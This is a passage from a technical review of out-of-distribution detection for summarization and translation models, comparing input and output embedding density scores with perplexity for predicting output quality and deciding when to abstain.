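| Llama2-7B | Far | 0.759 | 0.749 | 0.988 |
| Llama2-7B | Near | 0.603 | 0.445 | 0.926 |
| GPT2-XL | Far | 0.863 | 0.780 | 0.935 |
| GPT2-XL | Near | 0.832 | 0.793 | 0.949 |

The input embedding leads on all ten sets with GPT2-XL and on eight with Llama2-7B. The output embedding has its weakest average on the near-OOD sets with Llama2-7B, where it ranks the unfamiliar problems as slightly more typical than the familiar ones. That would make sense if the answers to all these problems are short, ordinary numbers.

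However, both models are decoder-only, so this does not compare an encoder with a decoder. Wang and colleagues take the input embedding from the first layer and the output embedding from the last, so the comparison mixes the difference between question and answer with the difference between an early and a late layer. The first layer has also had little opportunity to combine information across tokens, unlike the final encoder layer in PEGASUS.

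The trajectory score suggests that the model's states still contain the shift even when the answer does not show it. The score takes the average state of the answer's tokens at each layer, computes its Mahalanobis distance, and averages the absolute changes in distance between neighbouring layers. With Llama2-7B, the states of familiar problems settled in the later layers while those of unfamiliar problems kept changing, a difference that a detector restricted to the last layer misses.

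Mathematics is also difficult to compare on the input side. Wang and colleagues used SimCSE, a separate sentence encoder, to compare the embedding of "2+3+4=?" with those of two other expressions. The similarity was 0.65 for "8-0+9=?", another simple sum, but 0.83 for a product of powers of $x$ and $y$. The embedding apparently reflected shared symbols more than the kind of mathematics.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether longer outputs would help. They treated each of the five MATH branches in turn as in-domain and the other four as OOD, and used SimCSE to embed the written-out solutions instead of the short answers. The AUROCs still ranged from 0.40 to 0.92, and they conclude that writing out the steps does not solve the problem. But the average over the 20 pairs of branches was 0.71 for the solutions and 0.69 for the questions, so the output no longer did worse than the input. This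 is consistent with the idea that short answers had put the output at a disadvantage. The evidence is weak, because the solutions came with the dataset, the embeddings came from a separate encoder, and there is no matching result for short answers.

Multiple-choice questions are a more extreme case, since the output is one of four letters. In tests on eight school subjects, Wang and colleagues found that the input embedding did about as well as the trajectory score, while the output embedding performed poorly. A letter doesn't indicate whether the question was on physics or geography, although the internal states that produced it may.

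Summaries and translations have far more varied wording, so these results do not transfer directly. A narrow range of outputs could also make a shift either easier or harder to detect. The uniform style of BBC summaries may make deviations stand out, but if the model summarizes every article in that style, the output score may miss the shift.

### Does the output fit its source?

The explanations so far concern unusual inputs and outputs, but a translation about kidney patients is wrong mainly because it does not match its source. Neither the input Gaussian nor the output Gaussian of Ren and colleagues describes how the two texts should correspond. If someone swapped the summaries of two BBC articles, both summaries would be wrong even though all the texts would still be typical BBC writing.

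Adding the input and output distances would not solve this, because the sum treats the two embeddings as independent. A single Gaussian fitted to both embeddings would include their correlation. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, the MD was far larger for (1, −1) than for (1, 1). If the first number came from the input embedding and the second from the output embedding, each side alone would give both pairs an unremarkable MD of 1, and only the joint distance would show that (1, −1) is a mismatch.

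For PEGASUS, a joint Gaussian would have 2,048 dimensions and a covariance matrix with about 2.1 million distinct entries. The 10,000 training pairs in the Google study would be enough to make that matrix invertible, though the estimate would be noisier than for each side alone. A score based on this Gaussian might catch a football summary attached to a court report, but it would be unlikely to catch a wrong prison term because it would still rely on averages over all the tokens.

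Some of the baselines test the input and output together. The NLI score compares a summary with its article, and COMET and Prism score a translation together with its source. Perplexity is also conditional on the source, but it comes from the same model that made the mistake. A model that has begun a stock medical sentence may assign high probability to each next word, whatever the source was.

A second model can get around this by estimating how probable the source is given the translation. For example, "But be subtle about it" is a very improbable source for a translation about kidney patients. Müller and colleagues used this reverse probability as part of a method for choosing among candidate translations. They did not use it as a warning signal, but it would directly measure how well the translation accounts for the source, which both Gaussians leave out.

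The distance from the output Gaussian still depends partly on the source, because the decoder attends to the encoder's states at every step. If the decoder processed a summary with the wrong article, its states would differ from those for the right article, and the output distance might rise. Nobody fitted the Gaussian to detect such mismatches, and the studies of the two densities did not test whether it can.

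An experiment by Müller and colleagues suggests that decoder states can hold much of the source sentence. To keep translations closer to their sources, they trained a model to reconstruct the source from its decoder states, but the task was too easy and the reconstruction error soon became insignificant. They then had the model reconstruct the source from the translated words instead, to stop it from reserving part of its states for memorizing the source. This reduced hallucinations from 35% to 29%.

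An ordinary decoder is not specifically trained to store the source and may keep less of it. But whatever it keeps can raise the output distance for an unfamiliar source, whether or not the translation is correct. Correct and hallucinated translations could then both look unusual, because the output score would be detecting the unfamiliar source, as the input score already does, rather than a mismatch between the source and its translation.

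## Which side better predicts low-quality outputs?

The output score predicts the quality of summaries better than the input score does. Neither predicts translation quality well, and the model's own perplexity does better than both. Ren and colleagues correlated each score with the quality of the generated text. When they ranked the summaries from all datasets together, the input and output scores seemed almost equally useful. But within a single dataset, the input score was nearly useless, while the output score still had some predictive value on text from outside the BBC.

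### How good were the outputs?

Ren and colleagues recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge 400 summaries, 100 from each of four datasets. The workers lived in the United States, had a record of approved work on the site, and earned $0.80 per rating. Each worker gave a summary one overall score, and the researchers took the median of three scores as the summary's quality.

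The average rating fell from 3.49 on BBC articles (XSum) to 1.88 on SAMSum conversations, the lowest of the four datasets. But the conversations' ROUGE-1 score was 0.210, close to the CNN and Daily Mail articles' 0.226 and well above the Reddit stories' 0.140.

The human ratings are noisy too. The three ratings for a summary had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 0.9 points, so their median has an error of roughly half a point, which is more than the difference in average quality between BBC articles and CNN and Daily Mail articles. Even a perfect predictor of quality would therefore have a correlation below 1 with these ratings.

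The workers also had to give one score that covered several kinds of fault. The sample form in the study's appendix pairs a court report with a summary stating that the defendant was jailed for two years, but the article printed on the form never mentions the length of the jail term. One rater might treat this as a serious faithfulness error, and another might not notice it in a fluent and otherwise accurate summary.

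For translation, Ren and colleagues measured quality with BLEURT on 1,000 sentence pairs from each dataset. They had ten times as many examples per dataset as for summaries, but no direct human judgement.

### Correlations for summaries

The table gives Kendall's tau between each score and the human ratings, with signs set so that higher is better. The last column gives the *pooled* correlation, computed from a single ranking of all 400 summaries.

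| Score | XSum | CNN/DailyMail | Reddit TIFU | SAMSum | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD, input | 0.044 | −0.018 | −0.017 | 0.133 | 0.328 |
| RMD, input | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Binary logits, input | −0.022 | −0.061 | 0.028 | 0.106 | 0.233 |
| MD, output | 0.106 | −0.055 | 0.202 | 0.352 | 0.384 |
| RMD, output | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Binary logits, output | 0.199 | −0.100 | 0.091 | 0.026 | 0.213 |
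| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| NLI score | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.132 | 0.381 |

Input RMD has a pooled tau of 0.336, which means that, ignoring ties, it ranks two random summaries from the mixture correctly about 67% of the time. For two summaries of Reddit stories, its tau is only 0.017, so it ranks them correctly about 51% of the time, barely better than chance. Its highest tau on any single dataset is 0.133, on SAMSum.

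Output RMD has a slightly higher pooled tau of 0.385, and it also helps rank summaries by quality within the unfamiliar datasets. Its tau is 0.177 on CNN/DailyMail, 0.214 on Reddit stories and 0.314 on SAMSum. On the BBC articles it is only 0.053, so the output score is little help in identifying bad summaries of familiar texts.

### How can a score work overall but not within any dataset?

A pooled correlation can come entirely from differences between datasets. Suppose a summarizer writes four summaries of news articles and four of chat conversations, with these invented distances and qualities:

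| Source | Distance | Quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| News | 2 | 5 |
| News | 4 | 6 |
| News | 1 | 7 |
| News | 3 | 8 |
| Chat | 12 | 1 |
| Chat | 14 | 2 |
| Chat | 11 | 3 |
| Chat | 13 | 4 |

Four news summaries form six pairs. In three of these pairs, the summary with the smaller distance is better, and in the other three it is worse, so the tau within news is 0. The same is true of the four chat summaries. But in all 16 pairs of one news summary and one chat summary, the news summary has the smaller distance and the higher quality. Over all 28 pairs, the summary with the smaller distance is better in 22 and worse in 6, which gives a pooled tau of 16/28, or 0.57.

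In this example, the distance gives no information about quality beyond the labels "news" and "chat". A developer who received only news articles could not use the distance to choose between summaries, despite the pooled correlation of 0.57.

The same arithmetic applies to the study. Its 400 summaries form 79,800 pairs, of which 60,000 combine two datasets and only 19,800 come from a single dataset. If we ignore ties, the pooled tau is a weighted average:

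$$\tau_{\text{pooled}} \approx 0.25\,\tau_{\text{within}} + 0.75\,\tau_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\tau_{\text{within}}$ is the average of the four correlations within datasets, and $\tau_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation over pairs from different datasets. Ren and colleagues do not report $\tau_{\text{between}}$, but it follows from the other two numbers:

| Score | Within datasets | Between datasets (derived) | Pooled |
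|---|---|---|---|
| RMD, input | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| RMD, output | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Binary logits, input | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Binary logits, output | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Perplexity | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| NLI score | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

The input and output RMD scores are about equally good at comparing summaries from different datasets, and these cross-dataset pairs account for nearly all of input RMD's pooled correlation. Output RMD's pooled correlation is slightly higher. About four-fifths of that difference comes from pairs within the same dataset, although these make up only a quarter of all pairs.

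The pooled value also depends on the mixture of texts. The study used equal numbers from all four datasets, but a summarizer at a news company might receive 95% BBC-style articles and 5% chats. Only 9.5% of pairs would then contain one article and one chat. Even if input and output RMD ranked all of those pairs correctly, their pooled tau could not exceed about 0.11 and 0.14, respectively. Perplexity would get about 0.23 from the pairs of BBC articles alone. For a system that sees mostly familiar text, the correlation within the familiar dataset is therefore more informative than the pooled one.

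### Which differences are larger than the sampling error?

With only 100 summaries per dataset, some of these correlations may be due to chance. If a score had no relation to quality and there were no ties, the standard deviation of tau over random samples of $n$ summaries would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}}$$

For $n = 100$ this is about 0.07, so chance alone would keep tau between −0.13 and 0.13 in about 95% of samples. The 0.07 is approximate because the real data contain ties. With 100 summaries and only five possible ratings, at least 19% of the pairs in each dataset have equal quality.

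By this standard, input RMD shows no relation to quality on three of the datasets, and its correlation of 0.133 on SAMSum is borderline. Output RMD's correlation with quality is clearly above zero on all three unfamiliar datasets, by 2.6 to 4.6 standard errors, but not on the BBC articles.

The difference between the two sides' correlations would have a standard error of about 0.10 if their errors were independent. It is probably somewhat smaller, since both scores rank the same summaries. Output RMD leads by 0.21 on CNN/DailyMail, 0.20 on Reddit stories and 0.18 on SAMSum. Each lead is only about two standard errors, so none is convincing by itself. Together they are stronger evidence, because their average of 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.06.

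The pooled lead of 0.049 is much less certain, because even with 400 summaries the standard error of a difference is about 0.05 under the same assumption of independence. The smaller samples within each dataset establish fairly well that the output side is better, but the study's headline correlations do not.

The conclusion also depends on the output score. Plain output MD predicts quality at least as well as RMD on SAMSum and about equally well on Reddit stories, but on CNN/DailyMail its tau is −0.055, against 0.177 for RMD. The conclusion therefore holds for both distance scores on the two far-OOD datasets, but only for RMD on CNN/DailyMail. The output binary logits have no clear relation to quality on any of the unfamiliar datasets.

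The output distance works on unfamiliar text but not on BBC articles, and the reason is uncertain. On unfamiliar text, the summarizer sometimes makes gross errors, such as writing a copyright notice, and these may affect the decoder's states. Its failures on BBC articles are more likely to be factual mistakes in otherwise normal sentences, which an average over the tokens would probably miss. The NLI score, which checks the summary against the article, has its highest tau on the BBC articles, at 0.337. This fits the explanation, but the raters gave only an overall mark, so their ratings don't show which kinds of fault were common in each dataset.

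### Better detectors can be worse predictors

Binary logits detected unfamiliar news articles better than RMD on both the input and output sides, but predicted summary quality much less well. Their pooled taus are 0.233 on the input side and 0.213 on the output side, compared with 0.336 and 0.385 for RMD. Perplexity, which could not distinguish CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC articles, has a higher pooled tau than either binary logits score.

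The reason is probably the overlap between their scores for near-OOD and far-OOD texts. A detector that gave all unfamiliar texts the same high score would still rank a BBC summary above one from another source, which is usually right. But it could not rank a summary of a Daily Mail article against a summary of a chat, although the average ratings of these two datasets differ by 1.2 points. Half of the 60,000 pairs that combine two datasets do not include a BBC article, so such a detector could not make half of the useful comparisons.

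Its advantage over RMD is that it separates BBC articles more sharply from CNN and Daily Mail articles. This raises the AUROC considerably, but the average quality of the summaries in these two datasets differs by less than 0.4 points. A developer who chose a detector by its AUROC on near-OOD news would therefore select the score that is less useful for finding bad summaries.

This reversal does not occur in translation, where the input binary logits have a pooled tau of 0.202, slightly higher than input RMD's 0.195. The translation datasets do not fall into distinct near and far groups by average quality.

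### Correlations for translations

Below are each translation dataset's average BLEURT score and the correlations between BLEURT and four of the predictors. The datasets are in order of quality.

| Test set | Mean BLEURT | RMD, input | RMD, output | Perplexity | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.781 | 0.197 | 0.135 | 0.389 | 0.324 |
| newstest2014 | 0.731 | 0.091 | 0.049 | 0.337 | 0.397 |
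| Held-out in-domain | 0.674 | 0.147 | 0.086 | 0.309 | 0.184 |
| newsdiscusstest2015 | 0.671 | 0.115 | 0.095 | 0.375 | 0.443 |
| newsdiscussdev2015 | 0.664 | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.352 | 0.402 |
| Medicine | 0.643 | 0.013 | −0.026 | 0.224 | 0.253 |
| IT | 0.588 | −0.060 | −0.056 | 0.225 | 0.174 |
| MTNT | 0.565 | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.341 | 0.414 |
| Subtitles | 0.552 | 0.098 | 0.061 | 0.227 | 0.297 |
| Koran | 0.491 | −0.071 | −0.077 | 0.222 | 0.359 |
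| Pooled | – | 0.195 | 0.170 | 0.286 | 0.336 |

Input RMD correlates with output quality more strongly than output RMD does on nine of the ten datasets, but both correlations are weak. The average tau within datasets is 0.066 for input RMD and 0.039 for output RMD. With 1,000 sentences, the standard error of a single tau is about 0.02, so the difference may well be real, but it is too small to be of much use. Even on the legal texts, where input RMD does best, it would rank only about 60% of sentence pairs correctly.

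On the Koran and IT sets, both correlations are weakly negative but statistically significant. IT sentences that the detector scored as more unusual tended to have slightly better translations. Withholding the most unusual IT sentences would therefore not improve quality.

Input RMD does much better at ranking whole datasets. In 39 of the 45 pairs of datasets, the one that is easier to detect also has the lower average BLEURT score (counting the held-out in-domain sentences as having an AUROC of 0.5). The legal texts contribute to this result because input RMD ranks them as the most familiar and they have the best translations.

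The pooled tau is still only 0.195 because quality varies widely between sentences within each dataset. The ten datasets are equal in size, so only about a tenth of all compared pairs come from the same dataset. The pooled correlation therefore mostly reflects comparisons between datasets, even more than in summarization.

Plain MD predicts low quality less well than RMD. Its pooled tau is 0.007 on the input side and 0.083 on the output side, and its correlations within datasets are mostly negative, down to −0.171 for input MD on the legal texts. Sentence length could explain this. Short sentences tend to lie farther from the centre, because their averages retain more random variation. If short sentences are also easier to translate, a large distance would go with good quality. RMD would be less affected, because a short sentence is likely to be far from the background centre too, and subtracting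 that distance would cancel much of the effect. Ren and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it could be tested by comparing sentences of similar length.

Perplexity predicts translation quality far better than either density. It has a higher correlation than both RMD scores on every dataset. Its average tau within datasets (0.300) is about the same as its pooled tau (0.286), so its success doesn't depend on differences between domains.

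COMET, the separate quality model, has the highest pooled correlation, at 0.336, but does worse than perplexity on the held-out, legal and IT sentences. Part of its advantage may come from its similarity to BLEURT. Both are neural networks trained to imitate human judgements of translations, so they could share some errors, which would look like successful prediction. Human ratings of the translations would remove this doubt.

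### Perplexity becomes less reliable on unfamiliar text

In summarization, perplexity's correlation with quality falls as the texts become less like the BBC articles, from 0.256 on XSum to 0.186 on CNN/DailyMail, 0.081 on Reddit stories and 0.068 on SAMSum. Output RMD's correlation rises from 0.053 to 0.314 across the same datasets. Perplexity is thus the better predictor for familiar articles and output RMD for chat conversations.

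The difference of 0.188 between XSum and SAMSum is about two standard errors, so these two datasets alone would be weak evidence of a decline. Ren and colleagues also grouped the examples by OOD score and measured the correlation between perplexity and quality in each group. The correlation fell as the OOD score rose, whether they measured quality by human ratings, ROUGE-1 or BLEURT.

They relate this to two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, such as a sentence with several acceptable translations, while *epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data. On this view, perplexity mainly reflects aleatoric uncertainty, and distance from the training data reflects epistemic uncertainty. Perplexity would then miss many poor outputs on unfamiliar text, because these would often be due to epistemic uncertainty.

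The translation results fit this view less well. Perplexity's correlation is 0.309 on held-out sentences and between 0.222 and 0.227 on medicine, the Koran, IT and subtitles. The drop of about 0.085 is nearly three standard errors. But on MTNT, which input RMD detects with an AUROC of 0.943, the correlation is 0.341. It is also above 0.309 on the legal texts and all three WMT sets. Unfamiliarity alone does not make perplexity a bad predictor, and the study does not explain why the correlation falls on the Koran but not on MTNT.

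Even when perplexity correctly ranks sentences within a domain, it may be misleading about the domain as a whole. The translation model, for example, was overconfident on IT sentences, so someone who set a perplexity threshold on in-domain sentences would accept too many bad IT translations. The density scores have the opposite weakness, so Ren and colleagues combined the two.

### Does removing unusual inputs improve the rest?

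In *RAINPROOF* (2022), presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2023, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo independently tested the encoder side and reached a similar conclusion. They found that an OOD detector can discard texts that a model handles well and keep texts that it handles badly. They used small models from the Helsinki collection to translate German, Spanish or Dutch into English. Their in-domain data were mostly everyday sentences from the Tatoeba collection.

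The translation experiments tested two types of shift. In a *domain shift*, the language stayed the same but the text came from medical documents or the European Parliament. In a *language shift*, the model received a language it had not learned, such as Catalan instead of Spanish. Language shifts often caused obvious failures. For example, when given a Catalan sentence meaning "This bread is very delicious", the Spanish model returned it unchanged.

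For each score, Darrin and colleagues set a threshold that kept at least 80% of in-domain sentences, then compared the average BLEU (0 to 100) before and after removing the rejected sentences. The table shows the results for the Mahalanobis distance of the encoder's states and for the likelihood of the output, which is equivalent to perplexity.

| Shift | Filter | OOD sentences removed | BLEU change, in-domain | BLEU change, OOD | BLEU change, all |
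|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Encoder MD | 62.7% | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Domain | Likelihood | 24.2% | +3.8 | +4.3 | +4.7 |
| Language | Encoder MD | 60.1% | +0.1 | +2.3 | +5.2 |
| Language | Likelihood | 64.6% | +5.1 | +4.1 | +9.6 |

(These are averages over several models and datasets, so the change for all sentences need not lie between the other two.)

In the domain shifts, filtering by encoder distance removed nearly two-thirds of the unfamiliar sentences but did not improve the average quality of the remaining translations. Removing the unfamiliar sentences as a group could help little, because their average BLEU score before filtering was 43.3, not far below the in-domain average of 46.9. Within each group, the distance filter removed good and bad translations about equally. The likelihood filter removed far fewer unfamiliar sentences but raised the average by 4.7 points.

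In the language shifts, the encoder distance gave an overall gain of 5.2 points. The unfamiliar sentences averaged only 18.3 BLEU, against 60.5 in-domain, so removing many of them was bound to raise the average. Among in-domain sentences, the gain was only 0.1 points. The pattern is the same in the Google study, where the input score predicts quality mainly by separating good datasets from bad ones.

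The direct correlations are also weak. The correlation between the encoder distance and BLEU is at most 0.09 in absolute value, whether calculated over all sentences or separately for in-domain and OOD ones. For COMET, the maximum is 0.06. The correlations are somewhat larger, up to 0.29 on OOD sentences, for BERTScore, which compares a translation with its reference using a language model's embeddings. Darrin and colleagues suggest that a single Gaussian fits the encoder states badly, since their plots of these states show several separate clusters.

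They also found that the likelihood predicted quality less reliably under distribution shift. Its correlation with BLEU fell from 0.28 on in-domain sentences to 0.06 on out-of-distribution ones, and its correlation with COMET fell from 0.44 to 0.23. With BERTScore, the correlation changed sign, from 0.25 to −0.23. They warn that a likelihood filter therefore tends to remove unfamiliar sentences that the model translates well.

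Their filtering results partly contradict this warning. Averaged over both kinds of shift, the likelihood filter raised BLEU from 48.1 to 55.3, the largest gain of any score they tested, and it also improved results on the OOD sentences. The comparison may favour this filter somewhat, since they fine-tuned the translation model further for the likelihood baseline. BLEU and BERTScore may also rate translations differently. In either case, a score that correlates weakly with quality over its whole range can still be a useful filter, because a filter only needs to identify the worst cases.

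Darrin et al. did not test a density score on the decoder's states, so their results don't show whether the output side predicts quality better. Hofmann et al. and Vazhentsev et al. compared both sides on other models, but for OOD detection rather than output quality. No later study appears to have repeated the correlations with output quality, so the evidence for the output side's advantage in summarization comes from 300 rated summaries of unfamiliar texts, all generated by one model.

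A replication could well give a different result if it fitted the in-domain output Gaussian to the model's own summaries, as Hofmann and colleagues probably did, instead of to human-written ones. If the output score predicts quality because bad summaries differ from human-written ones, this change would make it a worse predictor. The existing ratings of the 400 summaries would be enough to test this, since only the Gaussians would change.

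## How should a system use the scores to decide when to abstain?

A system that receives mixed texts should combine perplexity with a density score, using output density for summaries and input density for translations. In tests by Ren and colleagues, the outputs selected with these combinations were slightly better than those selected with perplexity or density alone. A system that mainly needs to save computing time can check input density first and reject a text before running the decoder.

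### The quality-abstention curve

Suppose a system has written five summaries, and a score ranks them from most to least suspicious. In that order, their human ratings are 1, 4, 2, 3 and 5. If the system shows all five, the average rating is 3. Withholding the most suspicious summary raises the average to 3.5. Withholding the next one lowers it to 3.33, because that summary was rated 4. Withholding the next two, one at a time, raises the average to 4 and then 5.

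The quality-abstention curve plots the average quality of the remaining outputs against the share withheld. For five summaries rated 1 to 5, a system with a perfect score would withhold the worst first, and the average would rise from 3 to 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5. If the system withheld summaries at random, the average would stay at about 3.

Ren and colleagues compare scores by the area under this curve, which is larger when filtering by the score removes bad outputs early. A developer also needs the curve itself, because a working system operates at one point on it. The curve shows how many outputs the system must withhold to reach a given average quality.

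### Two ways to combine density with perplexity

Perplexity and density have different units and ranges, so adding the raw values would let one of them dominate. Ren and colleagues' first method replaces each value with its percentile rank. If a text has rank $R(x)$ in a list of $N$ texts, counting up from the lowest score, then

$$\mathrm{PR}(x) = \frac{R(x)}{N}\times 100 \qquad\qquad \mathrm{PR}_{\text{sum}}(x) = \mathrm{PR}_{\text{perplexity}}(x) + \mathrm{PR}_{\text{density}}(x)$$

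Here are three invented examples from a batch of 200 texts, with output RMD as the density score:

| Text | Perplexity rank | RMD rank | Perplexity percentile | RMD percentile | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC court report | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| BBC interview | 170 | 30 | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Chat transcript | 60 | 190 | 30 | 95 | 125 |

A system that used perplexity alone would withhold the interview first and treat the chat much like the court report. If it used the sum, it would withhold the chat first and the interview second. With a threshold of 110, it would withhold only the chat.

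The second method is a linear regression that predicts quality from perplexity, input RMD and output RMD. Ren and colleagues trained it on a random 10% of the data, measuring quality with ROUGE-1 for summaries and BLEURT for translations. The regression can learn how much weight to give each score, but it needs reference texts to learn from. The training sample also came from the same datasets as the test examples, so the study does not show how well the regression would work on a new kind of text.

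### Why a live system needs a calibration set

A text's percentile rank depends on the other texts in the list. Suppose the chat transcript has a higher RMD than every news article but is average among chats. In a batch of 180 articles and 20 chats, its rank is about 190 and its percentile 95. In a batch of 20 articles and 180 chats, its rank is about 110 and its percentile 55. If its perplexity percentile stays at 30, the sum falls from 125 to 85, and the system now shows the summary even though the transcript and summary are unchanged.

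Ren and colleagues computed their ranks within a list of test examples, which is fine for comparing methods. A live system receives texts one at a time and has no such list. The developer can instead store the scores of a fixed calibration set and compute the percentile of each new text's score among them.

The calibration set should include some of the unfamiliar texts that the system is likely to receive. If it holds only BBC articles, almost every chat and Reddit story will get an RMD percentile of 100, and so will many CNN articles. The percentiles would then no longer distinguish near-OOD texts from far-OOD ones, although the raw RMD scores can.

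When a system uses stored scores, its threshold is fixed, so the share of outputs it withholds varies with the texts it receives. For example, it withholds more on a day when more chats arrive. The quality-abstention curve fixes the share instead, so a developer who reads a 20% abstention rate off the curve should expect a different rate once the mix of texts changes.

### How much does combining help?

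These are the areas under the curves, with the human ratings divided by 5:

| Score | Summaries, human rating | Summaries, ROUGE-1 | Translations, BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.458 | 0.221 | 0.627 |
| RMD, input | 0.466 | 0.214 | 0.623 |
| RMD, output | 0.474 | 0.221 | 0.618 |
| Binary logits, input | 0.445 | 0.217 | 0.621 |
| Binary logits, output | 0.441 | 0.207 | 0.608 |
| NLI score | 0.469 | 0.207 | – |
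| COMET | – | – | 0.644 |
| Perplexity + input RMD | 0.468 | 0.222 | 0.647 |
| Perplexity + output RMD | 0.478 | 0.228 | 0.646 |
| Perplexity + both RMDs | 0.476 | 0.224 | 0.641 |
| Linear regression | 0.481 | 0.229 | 0.645 |

The areas are useful only for comparing scores with one another, because Ren and colleagues give no area for random abstention. Withholding summaries at random would leave the average human rating at 0.537, so the area over the full range of abstention rates would also be 0.537. Every area in that column is lower, even though most of the scores clearly beat chance, so they probably measured the area over only part of the range.

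The gaps are small. On the original five-point scale, the regression beats perplexity by roughly 0.12 points on average, and the sum of perplexity and output RMD beats output RMD alone by about 0.02. Suppose two scores are each used to keep 200 of the 400 rated summaries, and 50 of the 200 differ between them. If ratings vary by about one point from summary to summary, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.05 points, so the 0.02 gap could easily be chance. The 0.12 gap is more likely to be real, although perplexity and the regression probably differ on more than 50 summaries, which would make the standard error larger.

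In translation, the sum of perplexity and input RMD has an area only 0.003 larger than COMET's, but computing it doesn't require a second large model.

Adding both densities to perplexity does worse than adding only the better one, probably because the two densities largely measure the same thing, so a sum of three percentiles counts unfamiliarity twice and perplexity once. The regression can avoid this because its weights are fitted, and it does slightly better than any percentile sum on summaries, though not on translations.

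### Where does the gain come from?

In translation, all of the gain from adding input RMD to perplexity comes from comparing texts from different datasets. When the datasets are pooled, the sum has a Kendall's tau of 0.361, against 0.286 for perplexity alone. Within datasets, both average 0.30, and on the IT sentences the sum does worse (0.154 against 0.225). A translation system that receives only one kind of text would therefore gain nothing, on average, from adding input RMD.

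For summaries, by contrast, the sum of perplexity and output RMD has an average tau of 0.25 within datasets, compared with 0.15 for perplexity alone and 0.19 for output RMD alone. The sum does best on CNN and Daily Mail articles, where its tau of 0.350 is about twice that of either score alone. On Reddit stories and chats, it does worse than output RMD alone, because perplexity is only weakly related to quality there but still gets half the weight.

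Even for summaries, whether the system withholds an output depends mostly on which dataset the input came from. As Ren and colleagues raised the abstention rate using the summed score, the system removed summaries of Reddit stories and chats first, and it removed BBC, CNN and Daily Mail summaries only after the rate passed 30%. A system that withheld 25% of its outputs would probably still have shown the copyright notice produced as a summary of the article about the man in the creek.

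A much simpler rule, refusing every Reddit story and every chat without any score, would also do well on this mixture. It would withhold half the outputs and raise the average rating from 2.69 over all four datasets to 3.31. Ren and colleagues do not report this baseline. A developer who knows where each text comes from should try this rule first, then check whether a density score adds anything.

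The best single score can also change with the abstention rate. For summaries, output RMD does better than perplexity at almost every rate. For translations, perplexity does better than input RMD until the system withholds about 65% of the sentences, and input RMD does better above that.

The crossover probably occurs because a system with a high abstention rate should keep only the best datasets, and input RMD is good at ranking whole datasets. The legal, newstest2014 and held-out sentences make up 30% of the mixture, and their average BLEURT score is 0.729, compared with 0.636 for all ten datasets. At low rates, the system has to find the worst sentences in any dataset, and perplexity is better for this. Few translation services could withhold two-thirds of their output, so perplexity is more useful in practice.

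### Before or after decoding?

A system can use an input score to refuse a text before writing anything. It can compute the output score and perplexity only once the output is finished, so a product that displays words as the model writes them could not use either to withhold the output.

Hofmann and colleagues timed each step for PEGASUS on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, processing 32 articles of 512 tokens at once. The last column shows their times divided by 32.

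| Step | Time for 32 articles | Time per article |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.52 ms | 0.02 ms |
| AP-OOD | 6.58 ms | 0.21 ms |
| Encoder | 28.43 ms | 0.89 ms |
| Generating the summaries | 34,940 ms | 1,092 ms |

AP-OOD takes about 13 times as long as the Mahalanobis distance, but both times are negligible compared with generation time. If a system received 1,000 articles and refused 200 before decoding, running AP-OOD on all 1,000 would take about 0.2 seconds, and skipping 200 summaries would save about 218 seconds.

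Hofmann and colleagues fixed the length of the decoder's outputs, so ordinary BBC-style summaries could take a different amount of time. They also state that the encoder takes about 10% of the total time, but its share is below 0.1% according to the times in the table. The decoder takes most of the time by either figure.

All of these scores need little enough memory to be practical. For PEGASUS, whose embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, a covariance matrix takes about 4 MB at four bytes per entry. RMD needs two matrices on each side, so using both sides takes about 17 MB. AP-OOD's standard version takes about 4 MB per side. Binary logits need only 1,025 numbers per side, or about 4 KB. A nearest-neighbour score needs much more because it stores the training embeddings themselves, which take about 410 MB for 100,000 texts.

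A system that checks only the input can't use the combined score. For summaries, this lowers the area from 0.478 to 0.466, or about 0.06 points on the five-point scale. For translations, the area falls from 0.647 to 0.623.

A system could also first refuse inputs that are very far from the training data, then use the combined score to judge the outputs for the rest. Neither Ren and colleagues nor Hofmann and colleagues tested such a system, but the far-OOD results suggest that the first stage is easy. With an input RMD threshold that accepts 95% of BBC articles, the system would accept only about one in 10,000 Reddit stories or chats. The developer could therefore raise the threshold to admit other news and probably still refuse most chats.

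The system may also be able to repair an input instead of refusing it. Ren and colleagues removed one sentence at a time from an article and recomputed its OOD score. If removing a sentence lowers the score, that sentence was making the article look unfamiliar. In a Newsroom article that contained tweets with emojis, the method marked the tweets as unfamiliar and the main text as familiar. For a 30-sentence article, this takes 31 passes through the encoder, or about 28 milliseconds at the speed above. A system could delete the unfamiliar passages and try again, although Ren and colleagues did not test whether this improves the summaries.

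### How many unfamiliar texts get through?

An FPR95 value is easier to judge as a count, so the table below shows how many of 1,000 texts from other collections each detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 950 of 1,000 BBC articles. The counts are based on Hofmann and colleagues' measurements, and all three detectors used background text.

| Detector | CNN/DailyMail, input | CNN/DailyMail, output | Newsroom, input | Newsroom, output | SAMSum, input | SAMSum, output |
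|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMD | 626 | 252 | 284 | 87 | 0 | 10 |
| Binary logits | 18 | 58 | 20 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| AP-OOD | 1 | 20 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

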